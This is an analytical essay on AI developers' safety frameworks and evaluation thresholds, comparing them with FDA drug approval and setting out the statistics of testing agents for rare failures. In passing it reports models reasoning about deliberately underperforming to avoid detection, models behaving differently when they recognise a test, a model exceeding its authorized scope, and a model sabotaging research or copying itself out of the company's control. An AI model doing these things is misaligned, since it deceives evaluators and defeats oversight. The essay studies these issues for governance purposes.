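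Anthropic changed its pledge openly, before any test had triggered the old one. This is better than breaking the pledge in a crisis, but a company that expected to reach the threshold and doubted it would want to stop would probably have done the same.

### Twice the rate of progress

Anthropic then revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in five months. Version 3.0 described it as AI compressing two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year. In April 2026 Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the rate of progress in AI abilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a company making steady progress would not cross the threshold, even if that progress would have been much slower without AI tools. The baseline became both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it had seen over at least three model generations.

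Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this hard to define. The choice of definition makes a large difference. In an investigation by METR that autumn, Anthropic's employees estimated that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. But the models' benchmark scores had improved only about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

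The threshold is 2, and Anthropic had not set how much error it would tolerate. If we treat METR's interval as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true figure is at least 2 is about 40 percent. The threshold would therefore have counted as crossed under a rule that requires the company to rule out a crossing, but not under a rule that requires a crossing to be more likely than not. METR's baseline also differs somewhat from the policy's, since AI may already have been helping before October 2025.

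It is no surprise, then, that people reached different conclusions from similar evidence:

- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.
- Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed it. She works at METR but was not part of the investigation.
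- Anthropic wrote in the documents for its stock-market flotation that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended them to say it had met it, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones.
- The day before, in its report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty.

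Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall direction. The difference still matters, because the policy's minimum requirement for outside review applies when a heavily redacted risk report covers a highly capable model. On a literal reading, a threshold met by expectation alone may not trigger that requirement, although Anthropic had invited METR to do a review anyway.

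Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair reason for secrecy, and also a reason to let an outside body decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

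Others considered the threshold irrelevant. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks, published a statement condemning Anthropic for racing towards self-improving AI. The institute's chairman, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of warning the public about such systems while presenting them to investors as its competitive advantage, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

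Another of Anthropic's promises was easier to judge. In February 2026 the company aimed to be at least as good, by 1 January 2027, at finding ways around its weapons filters as all the participants in its public bug bounties combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, based on a comparison with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic had specified the task, the comparison and the date in advance, but not how to weigh the two sets of findings against each other, and it did the weighing itself.

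### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its framework and added a clause allowing it to "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) connects the change to commercial pressure to release models quickly.

OpenAI set conditions in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) for adjusting its safeguards in response to a rival developer, and no test result prompted it to do so. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

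This exception is narrower than Anthropic's, and its most useful condition is the announcement, because anyone can check whether OpenAI made it. But OpenAI itself judges whether the other conditions are met. The exception may do little harm if only one company has one, but once several do, each can respond to the last company's adjustment with its own, and safeguards could weaken with each round without any company breaking its word.

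The same rewrite removed persuasion from the list of dangers with thresholds. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an earlier post by the blogger who wrote *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, disputes this and points to the original Critical threshold, a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. Such a model would surely be capable of severe harm. Dropping the category ended the commitment without anyone having to decide whether a model had reached the threshold.

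### Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its Critical level for the first time. For cyberattacks, the framework's definition of this level includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model at this level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the critical level of cyber capability. It had concluded this the night before, based on internal tests from the previous few days and expert opinion. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described the evidence as preliminary and gave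 a second reason for stronger safeguards, which was that its own agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. It had also paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release.

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level and began releasing it two days later (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). It restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

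OpenAI kept its promise, as far as outsiders can tell. It treated "cannot rule out" as enough reason to act, which is the cautious choice when no one has fixed how much error to tolerate. But it had promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and only OpenAI decided that four weeks of work had achieved this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's management makes the final decision.

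At the end of September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The framework's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement, but not a model that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI seems to have used its discretion to be stricter than the framework required. By mid-November it had launched a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Techkoll. OpenAI had not published a threshold for staying within authorized scope, so outsiders could not tell how much better the later model had to do.

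### A promise to oneself

When the FDA agrees to a trial design, it makes a promise to a company that spends money relying on it, knows if the agency breaks it, and can appeal or complain to Congress. An AI developer with a safety framework has no such counterpart. It writes the standard, pays for the test, reads the result and profits from release. It can also cancel the standard, as if Amarin had held the FDA's power to cancel their agreement about Vascepa.

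The FDA has been tempted to be too strict as well as too lenient, but a developer with a finished and profitable model has more reason to be lenient and is likely to err that way. Leniency would harm members of the public, who could not show a court that they had relied on the promise and may never learn that a model came close to the threshold.

A developer can also easily cancel a promise it has made to itself. Anthropic's chief executive and its safety officer propose changes to its commitments, and the board approves them after consulting a trust set up to guard the company's mission. Anthropic has to publish each change by the day it takes effect and record how it differs from the last version. Much of this history comes from that careful changelog, which makes changes visible but doesn't make them difficult to adopt.

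Companies do have some reasons to keep such promises. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that safety practices attract talented staff, which leads competitors to copy those practices. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice decided their choice. This probably works for practices that recruits can see, such as publishing risk reports. It should work less well for a delay that loses a company its lead, because staff who hold shares would lose money too.

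An AI developer's framework applies only to that developer, so a strict one can put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. Drug companies don't have this problem because a regulator's standard applies to all of them. In the same essay, from the end of November 2026, Amodei recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic itself adopted a wait of 14 days. Amodei said this wait might lengthen over time.

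The gap gives a rough idea of how much a company will do alone compared with what it says everyone should do. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said that no safety incident had forced it to, so it would be unfair to call the gap simple hypocrisy. A delay that long can lose a company ground when the leading American companies are only months apart. But the delay, like OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, was voluntary, and nothing obliges a company to keep being stricter than its policy.

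### What the law fixes

The European Union has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations, order a model off the market, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

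A code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, goes into more detail about thresholds. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not yet reached. This last requirement prevents a developer from waiting until its model has passed every threshold and then declaring thresholds useless. Requiring measurable levels should also rule out a level defined only by the word "significant". But the developer still chooses the levels and tests, and the code's provision on risk levels sets no universal passing score or error rate. The Commission's power to order a withdrawal is closer to discretion than to an announced standard.

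California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that includes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can now enforce what was a developer's promise to itself, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a breach. The developer can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Under such a law, a company would have been in breach if it ignored its own ASL-3 standard, but not if it amended the standard eight days before a release and gave its reasons.

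Companies have also separated their legal compliance documents from their better-known ones. Anthropic handles legal requirements in a separate compliance framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* for California's law and the European code, and it describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework is the weaker of its two documents and contains nothing binding about models used only inside the company. An innocent explanation for the separation is that a company would publish fewer ambitious goals if it could be fined for missing any of them. The separation also means that a court would not necessarily enforce the promises that are discussed most.

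New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has an audit law and California has a registry of auditors. Both deal more with who checks a developer's work than with the standard that work has to meet.

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. According to the Associated Press and *Forbes*, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Even if every company kept to it, the accord would establish who reviews the evidence but not which evidence should stop a release.

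Amodei has proposed legislation that would go further. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed organizations would test it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that regulators could block a release, or even internal training, if they judged the risk unacceptable. By contrast, critics of an earlier draft bill that leaked from Anthropic thought it would override much of state law and make it very hard for the government to block a model.

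thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents the new proposal as a minimum and opposes broad preemption of state law, but doubts that the best practices of any current company are adequate. Amodei's plan would take the final decision away from the developer, which the frameworks never did. But "unacceptable" is no more precise than "significant", so unless the legislation also fixed the tests and the tolerated error, developers would face a regulator that decides after seeing the results.

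## Which of the results about incentives hold for AI evaluations

The models of drug approval assume that a sponsor can't sell its product without approval and has to spend a lot on evidence to get it. An AI developer can usually release a model without anyone's approval, and testing probably costs little compared with what the model earns. Given these differences, some of the results about drugs still hold for AI, and others fail or reverse.

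### From drugs to AI models

| | Drugs | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Drug company | Developer |
| Regulator | A public agency | Usually the developer itself, though several proposals would create an agency |
| Bad product | A useless or harmful drug | A model with dangerous abilities that its safeguards don't contain |
| Who runs the test | The company, in a trial whose design the agency can review | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators |
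| Cost of the test | $119 million | $5 million |
| Profit from approval | $802 million | $1 billion |
| Deterrent level | 14.9% | 0.5% |
| If there is no evidence | The company can't sell the drug | The developer can usually release the model |

The drug figures are Tetenov's averages. The AI figures here and below are illustrations, not estimates. Real costs must vary widely, since a set of automated questions is much cheaper than a laboratory trial with novices.

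A regulator will find it harder to form a prior belief about an AI model than about a drug. The FDA has seen thousands of drugs succeed or fail, but only a few developers train the most advanced models, and a new model can often do things that earlier ones couldn't. This favours Tetenov's approach, which doesn't need a prior, over Henry and Ottaviani's.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose first that the law bars a developer from releasing a model until it has shown that the model is safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such a system might develop. Before starting a training run, a developer would submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Later, regulators would use independent tests to decide whether to allow the model's release, and could ask for more tests or better safeguards if the results weren't good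 enough.

Henry and Ottaviani's reasoning applies to AI evaluations because the developer can profit only by producing evidence. But their case for leniency depends on evidence being expensive. In the two-test example, a lenient promise helped only when each test cost between about 25 and 54 percent of the value of approval. For a release worth $1 billion, that is $245 million to $540 million per test. A $5 million evaluation is far below this range, so the developer would run both tests anyway, and the regulator would lose evidence by promising to approve after one.

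Leniency could matter more for the research that has to come before the test, such as inventing safeguards that withstand attack. Suppose this research has two stages that cost $300 million each, with the same chances of success as the two tests. A developer that expects the regulator to require both stages would lose $84 million on average by starting, so it doesn't start. If the regulator promises to approve after one successful stage, the developer expects to gain $240 million.

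The standard also has to be achievable, because announcing one that no known method can meet gives developers little reason to try. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an approval system for AI, says the main obstacles include the lack of a complete list of safety requirements and of reliable experiments to show that each one is met.

Suppose instead that a developer may release a model unless a test shows that it is dangerous, and that the model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. If the test reveals the danger, the developer has to delay the release and add safeguards, at a total cost of $300 million. A weak test finds the danger 30 percent of the time and a thorough one 90 percent.

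| | Weak test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to the developer from a finding of danger | $18 million | $54 million |
| Chance that the model is dangerous if the test finds nothing | 15% | 2.4% |

The thorough test is much more informative, but it raises the developer's expected losses by $36 million, not counting the cost of the extra work. A clean result from either test leads to the same release, so the developer gains from a test that finds nothing. The easiest way to get that result is to make little effort to draw out the model's abilities.

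Leniency doesn't solve this problem. If a finding of danger cost the developer only $150 million, the thorough test would add $18 million to its expected losses instead of $36 million. If the finding cost nothing, the developer would no longer have a reason to avoid the thorough test, but it still wouldn't have a reason to pay for it. A lower standard makes the reward easier for a drug company to get, but it can't do that for the developer, which already gets the reward without doing any research.

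Liability can give the developer a reason to look for dangers. If the developer had to pay $1 billion after releasing a dangerous model, each danger it found would save it $700 million, and the thorough test would be worth $84 million more to it than the weak one. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2023) finds that neither approval nor liability alone gives the best outcome for society. Combining mandatory testing with liability achieves that outcome when tests are cheap, even if developers can't pay for all the harm they cause.

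Without strong liability, the rule has to specify how thorough the elicitation must be or require someone other than the developer to run the test. Outside testing works only if the evaluators get enough access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators usually have only days to test a model, and often can only send it questions and read its answers. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

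Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators miss fewer dangers if they can also inspect a model's internal workings and train it further. They suggest considering such access when the decision to release depends on the results. Granting it could expose trade secrets and takes up the developer's staff time, though they think safeguards from other industries can limit both problems. The European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means in practice, so a developer can still weaken an outside test by limiting what the evaluators see.

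A developer can also shift the burden of proof onto itself by adding safeguards whenever it can't rule out a danger, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A weak test then rules nothing out, and the developer gains from a thorough test that supports a claim of safety. How well this incentive works depends on the standard for ruling out a danger, which these companies set themselves.

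### Penalties and repeated tests

In the illustration, the deterrent level is only 0.5 percent because the test costs so little compared with the value of the release. Delay raises the level only slightly, because a developer that needs approval to release the model loses no sales while it waits for a test the model then fails.

A regulator can raise the level by charging a penalty, F, when a model fails. With a test cost of c, a release worth b and a probability α that a dangerous model passes, the developer expects to earn

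α × b − (1 − α) × F − c

This is zero when α = (c + F)/(b + F). A $50 million penalty therefore raises the deterrent level to about 5.2 percent.

| Penalty for failing | Deterrent level for a $1 billion release | Smallest release worth testing for a safe model that passes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | $6 million |
| $50 million | 5.2% | $19 million |
| $200 million | 17.1% | $56 million |
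| $1 billion | 50.2% | $256 million |

A fixed penalty has the drawback shown in the last column: it keeps small developers with safe models from applying, because safe models sometimes fail too. A penalty that grows with the value of the release would be fairer. Alternatively, the regulator could charge only for dangerous models that pass and later cause harm, so that developers wouldn't pay for false alarms.

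A penalty works much better when failing the test also blocks the release. If the developer could fail, pay $50 million and release the model anyway, it would still earn nearly $1 billion. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) says large technology companies often treat existing fines as a budget item. Drug companies have a stronger reason to comply because they can't enter the market without approval.

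Repeated tests can undo this protection. A dangerous model with a 5 percent chance of passing a test has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts, as does a worthless drug tested on ten patient groups. With a $50 million penalty for every failure, each attempt loses $2.5 million on average, so the developer doesn't start. If the developer pays a single penalty only when all ten attempts fail, it expects to gain about $330 million. The regulator therefore has to count every attempt and penalize every failure.

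Tetenov could assume that each new drug trial costs as much as the last, but an AI test may be expensive to design and almost free to run again. If the $5 million covers all ten attempts and there is no penalty, the chance of passing each attempt has to be about 0.05 percent to keep the chance of passing at least once below 0.5 percent.

Ten runs of the same test on the same model are not independent, so they give the developer less of an advantage than ten independent trials would. But the developer can change the model slightly between runs and stop when it passes. The developer can also rehearse a published test privately, with no penalty for failing, and submit the model only once it passes, which a drug company can't do with a Phase III trial. After such rehearsal, a small error rate on the official attempt would mean very little.

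### A dangerous model that the developer can fix

The deterrence calculation treats a bad product as permanently bad, but a developer can often add safeguards and try again. In that case, the developer chooses between fixing the model before the test and hoping to pass without the fix.

Suppose safeguards cost s, and a model that has them always passes. If the developer submits the model without them and fails, it has to add them and pay for a second test, and it loses D because the release is late. Fixing the model first is better when α is below

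(c + D)/(s + c + D)

The value of the release does not affect the calculation because the developer gets it either way. If safeguards cost $50 million, the level is 9.1 percent if a failure causes no delay and 63 percent if it causes a month's delay costing $80 million. Even a poor test can therefore lead a developer to make its model safe first, provided the developer knows about the danger and can fix it cheaply.

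Competition can reverse this. Suppose fixing the model takes long enough for a rival to release first, and the lost lead is worth $700 million. Including that loss, the safeguards cost $750 million, and if delay has no other cost, the level falls to 0.7 percent. A developer in a close race is then almost as tempted to take its chances as one that can't fix its model.

### Developers that don't know what their models can do

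Deterrence works on developers that know their model is dangerous, but developers often don't know this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of evaluating advanced models as being at an early stage and notes that people often discover unexpected abilities after a system is in use.

If safe models pass 80 percent of the time, a developer that is 90 percent sure its model is safe expects to earn more than $700 million from applying, however strict the test is with dangerous models. No significance level would deter it from applying, so the test itself has to detect dangerous models.

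The regulator then has to choose the significance level by weighing the harms. Out of 100 such models, 72 are safe and pass. At a 5 percent level, an average of 0.5 dangerous models also pass. If the harm from one dangerous release is 1,000 times the benefit of a safe one, the expected harm is 500 against a benefit of 72, and the regulator would do better to approve nothing. Approval is worthwhile only if the level is below about 0.7 percent. This threshold is close to the deterrent level without penalties only by coincidence, because it depends on the harm to the public and not on the developer's profit.

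A significance level also protects only against passing a test by luck. Randomization lets a drug trial keep the chance that an ineffective drug will pass by luck at 5 percent. An AI model may pass because the testers didn't ask the right questions, and more runs of the same test won't correct that.

An AI model can also affect the result of its own evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's o3 model that included questions about dangerous subjects and a warning that high scores could lead to the ability being removed. It reproduces reasoning from such tests that mentions deliberately performing worse to avoid detection. Drugs don't respond to the purpose of a trial, and none of the models of drug approval allow for a product that does.

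### Harm to others, later changes and use before release

Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who never used it. The developer's incentives are the same as in the drug models, but the regulator's break-even belief is much higher. If the harm from a dangerous release is 99 times the benefit of a safe one, the regulator breaks even only when it is 99 percent sure that the model is safe.

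That leaves some room for leniency, but less than for most drugs. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent certainty takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about ten. A regulator that would require 99.9 percent if it set the standard after testing could still encourage research by promising beforehand to accept something closer to 99 percent.

Rivals also make a rejection less useful. The FDA can keep a bad drug off the American market permanently. If a foreign developer releases an equally dangerous AI model three months after the regulator rejects one, the rejection has only delayed the danger by three months. This weakens the case for strict national rules, though the delay may give companies enough time to repair the software flaws that a model could exploit.

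An approved drug is a fixed chemical, but a developer can keep training an AI model after approval or connect it to new tools. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that a safety argument based on a model's lack of ability has to account for such changes, and for the possibility that the model hid its abilities during the test. Meeting the standard when tested is therefore little evidence about a much-modified version. Unless major changes required a new test, developers would have an incentive to submit a weak version and improve it afterwards.

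Before releasing a model, a developer can also use it internally to write software or do research. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* considers the danger that such a model sabotages AI research or copies itself out of the company's control. A rule that applies only at release doesn't prevent these harms. Internal use also weakens the rule's incentives, because the developer can still earn money from a rejected model. If internal use accounts for $400 million of a model's $1 billion value, failing the test costs the developer only the other $600 million.

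For this reason, *Certified Safe* and Belfield both propose starting oversight before training. But there is nothing to test at that stage, so the regulator has to rely on forecasts of what the model will be able to do, and those forecasts miss unexpected abilities.

### Models of regulation made for AI

Little formal work appears to apply models of approval or persuasion directly to AI, and most of the available examples don't address how much evidence to demand.

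In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask which company a safety rule should apply to. A general developer builds a model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can pay to make the product safer, and in the simplest version its cost is the square of its contribution. Their joint revenue equals the final level of safety.

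The table applies their formulas to two companies that split the revenue equally.

| | General developer's contribution | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| General developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The weak rule reduces safety from 0.50 to 0.38. The specialist now has to reach the minimum whatever the general developer does, so the general developer stops paying for safety and leaves all the safety work to the specialist. It loses a little revenue but saves everything it was spending on safety.

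Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, if the companies share the revenue in any proportion, some weak rule backfires. A minimum safety requirement for the specialist can't backfire if it is at or above the level of safety reached without regulation. Suitable rules for both companies increase safety and both companies' profits, because each company can count on the other's contribution. Regulation therefore acts as a commitment here too, but it binds the companies to each other rather than the regulator to a standard.

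This result is a good reason not to regulate only the companies that adapt AI models. It is less relevant to evaluations, because the regulator in the theoretical model observes safety perfectly and no one needs a test. The companies in it also earn more when their product is safer. That may be true of a medical tool, but it is much less likely when safety means protection against a weapon that would harm strangers.

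Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the 2023 paper, come closer to the problem of approval. They find that a tax equal to a model's expected harm falls short of the best outcome because developers and the regulator disagree about the risks, and the regulator can't observe what developers believe. In their best policy, the regulator first chooses between immediate release and a trial in a restricted setting, then uses what it has learned to decide whether to release the model publicly or withdraw it.

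Their solution gets around the developer's reluctance to look for danger by letting the regulator decide whether the trial happens. It also depends on the trial revealing something and on withdrawal being possible. Withdrawal is realistic if the model runs only on the developer's computers, but the regulator can't get back copies that other people have downloaded.

A regulator could also widen access gradually. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) studies a regulator that is learning about a technology but doesn't know what private companies have learned, and finds that adjusting quotas over time protects the regulator best in the worst case. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends Bates and colleagues' contracts to trials that change as results come in. In its example, the regulator decides how widely a company may sell a drug. An AI regulator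 could similarly allow release to a few hundred organizations first and to the public after more evidence.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory of persuasion to AI, with the AI system as the informed party and its user as the decision-maker. It analyzes how well off the user can still be when the system has a different goal from the user's and chooses what to reveal. This could be a starting point for studying models that hide their abilities from evaluators, although it doesn't include a developer or regulator.

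### An FDA for AI

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's errors with Ting, and Carson Ezell examine the pitfalls and plausibility of approving AI models the way the FDA approves drugs. *Certified Safe* cites the paper on the difficulty of listing every requirement a safe model should meet when the risks are so new.

*Certified Safe* is more hopeful and bases its design mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need approval. The regulator would authorize the training run and, during training, list the requirements for release. The developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each requirement, and run them after training.

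This is a useful compromise on timing. The regulator would fix its standard after seeing something of the model but before the final tests, which partly answers Anthropic's complaint that tests specified far in advance become outdated. But the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training by the time it learns the exact requirements, which leaves it as exposed as a drug company whose regulator has discretion. Announcing the main requirements before training and leaving only the details for later would reduce the problem.

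The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes an FDA for AI. It argues that giving an agency power over releases would create legal uncertainty, let the industry capture the agency, and let the government punish companies it dislikes. But it considers the current American arrangement worse in some ways. By its account, Anthropic had tested its Fable model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe, but the White House then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the company's models. Anthropic couldn't enforce the ban, so it shut the models down for weeks. Cato complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

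These criticisms apply most strongly when the regulator has discretion. A published standard would let a company show that the government had treated it unfairly, though an agency can depart from its standard, as the FDA has. A standard wouldn't answer the objection that requiring approval slows down a fast-moving industry. That delay has to be weighed against the harm from releasing a dangerous model.

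The American government has a standard of a kind. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners get it. A classified benchmark of cyber abilities determines which models qualify, and developers remain free to release them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalized the framework in August but hadn't published it by September.

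Secrecy makes it harder for developers to rehearse the test. But it also prevents them from directing their safety research towards the standard, or telling whether the government has changed it between models. The government could avoid most of this problem by publishing the threshold and the consequences of reaching it, and keeping only the test questions secret.

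## Writing an advance standard for an AI evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to sell an AI agent that does software work on its customers' computers. The main worry is that the agent will sometimes enter systems it has no permission to use. A regulator promises to approve the agent if it does this in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. This standard leaves open how many tasks to test, what counts as entering a system, and what to do if the test turns out to be faulty.

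### Counting failures

An agent that fails 1 task in 1,000 has a probability of 0.999ⁿ of completing n independent trials without a failure, which falls to 5 percent at n = 2,995. A regulator that requires 2,995 trials without a failure therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of approving an agent that fails at least 1 task in 1,000.

A shortcut called the *rule of three* gives nearly the same answer. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses this rule to decide when to stop collecting data on an agent, and notes that the rule assumes n is fixed in advance.

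A reported failure rate of zero means little without the number of trials. OpenAI tested whether its models go beyond their authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0 percent. Astra's true rate could still be almost 3 percent if the test used 100 independent runs, but at most about 0.1 percent if it used 3,000. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) is more careful. It reports 604 cases without a failure and claims only that the failure rate is below about 0.5 percent for the mixture of cases it tested.

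Suppose the agent fails once in the 2,995 trials. The developer points out that it only opened a harmless file, and the regulator excuses the failure. If the regulator would have excused any single failure, the real rule was "at most one failure", and an agent that fails 1 time in 1,000 had about a 20 percent chance of passing. To allow one failure and keep that chance at 5 percent, the regulator needs about 4,740 trials.

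| Rule | Trials | Chance of passing if the agent fails 1 in 1,000 | Chance of passing if it fails 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 2,995 | 5% | 74% |
| No failures, but the regulator excuses one afterwards | 2,995 | 20% | 96% |
| Up to one failure, announced in advance | 4,740 | 5% | 92% |
| Up to two failures, announced in advance | 6,290 | 5% | 97% |

As the last column shows, the strict rule rejects a quarter of agents that are ten times better than they need to be, so the regulator will be tempted to excuse a failure. A regulator that expects this temptation should plan for the extra trials.

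Starting the count again after each failure is worse. A tester who waits for 2,995 clean trials in a row will eventually approve any agent that sometimes succeeds, and an agent that fails 1 time in 1,000 will pass after about 19,000 trials on average. The e-values described earlier let a developer continue after a failure and still limit false approvals. If the e-value compares a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with one of 1 in 1,000, each clean trial multiplies it by about 1.0009 and each failure divides it by ten. Without failures, it reaches 20, the level that keeps false approvals to 5 percent, after 3,327 trials. Each failure adds about 2,560 clean trials to that requirement.

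A standard has to specify whether a developer can release an AI system when the test result is inconclusive. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, has three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. If an agent has to succeed at least 85 percent of the time and succeeds in 45 of 50 trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 79 to 96 percent, so the verdict is inconclusive. If the standard allows release in that case, the developer has a reason to run a small test, because small tests are more likely to be inconclusive.

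### When the trials are not what they seem

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the test conditions are like those of use. AI tests often break both assumptions.

Writing thousands of realistic tasks takes a lot of work, so testers often write a few and run each one many times. Suppose the 2,995 trials are 30 tasks, each run about 100 times. If the agent always fails on some tasks and never on others, the repeats add no information, and success on all 30 rules out only failure rates above 9.5 percent. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) studies how agents handle faults in their tools by running the same 24 tasks repeatedly, so it bases its conclusions on differences between tasks rather than on the number of trials.

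The conditions of use are harder to reproduce. Customers bring tasks that no tester thought of, and some users look for failures on purpose. Someone who can try 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of triggering a failure that occurs 1 time in 1,000. Meeting a standard for ordinary mistakes is therefore weak evidence that the agent can withstand deliberate misuse. Testing for that requires people who try to attack the system.

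A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark by a team that includes UK government researchers, notes that this can bias a result in either direction. The model may behave well because testers are watching, or badly because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

The evidence is mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo in which models misbehaved covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a different study, in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked that they were in a test. Both findings could be right, because a model's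 remarks only roughly indicate whether it has recognised a test.

An agent can ruin a test of rare failures even if it recognises only some of the tasks as tests. Suppose our agent fails 1 time in 1,000 in use, but recognises 90 percent of the test tasks and behaves perfectly in those. It then fails in only 1 in 10,000 trials and has a 74 percent chance of passing the strictest rule in the table. More trials of the same kind wouldn't correct this underestimate of its failure rate.

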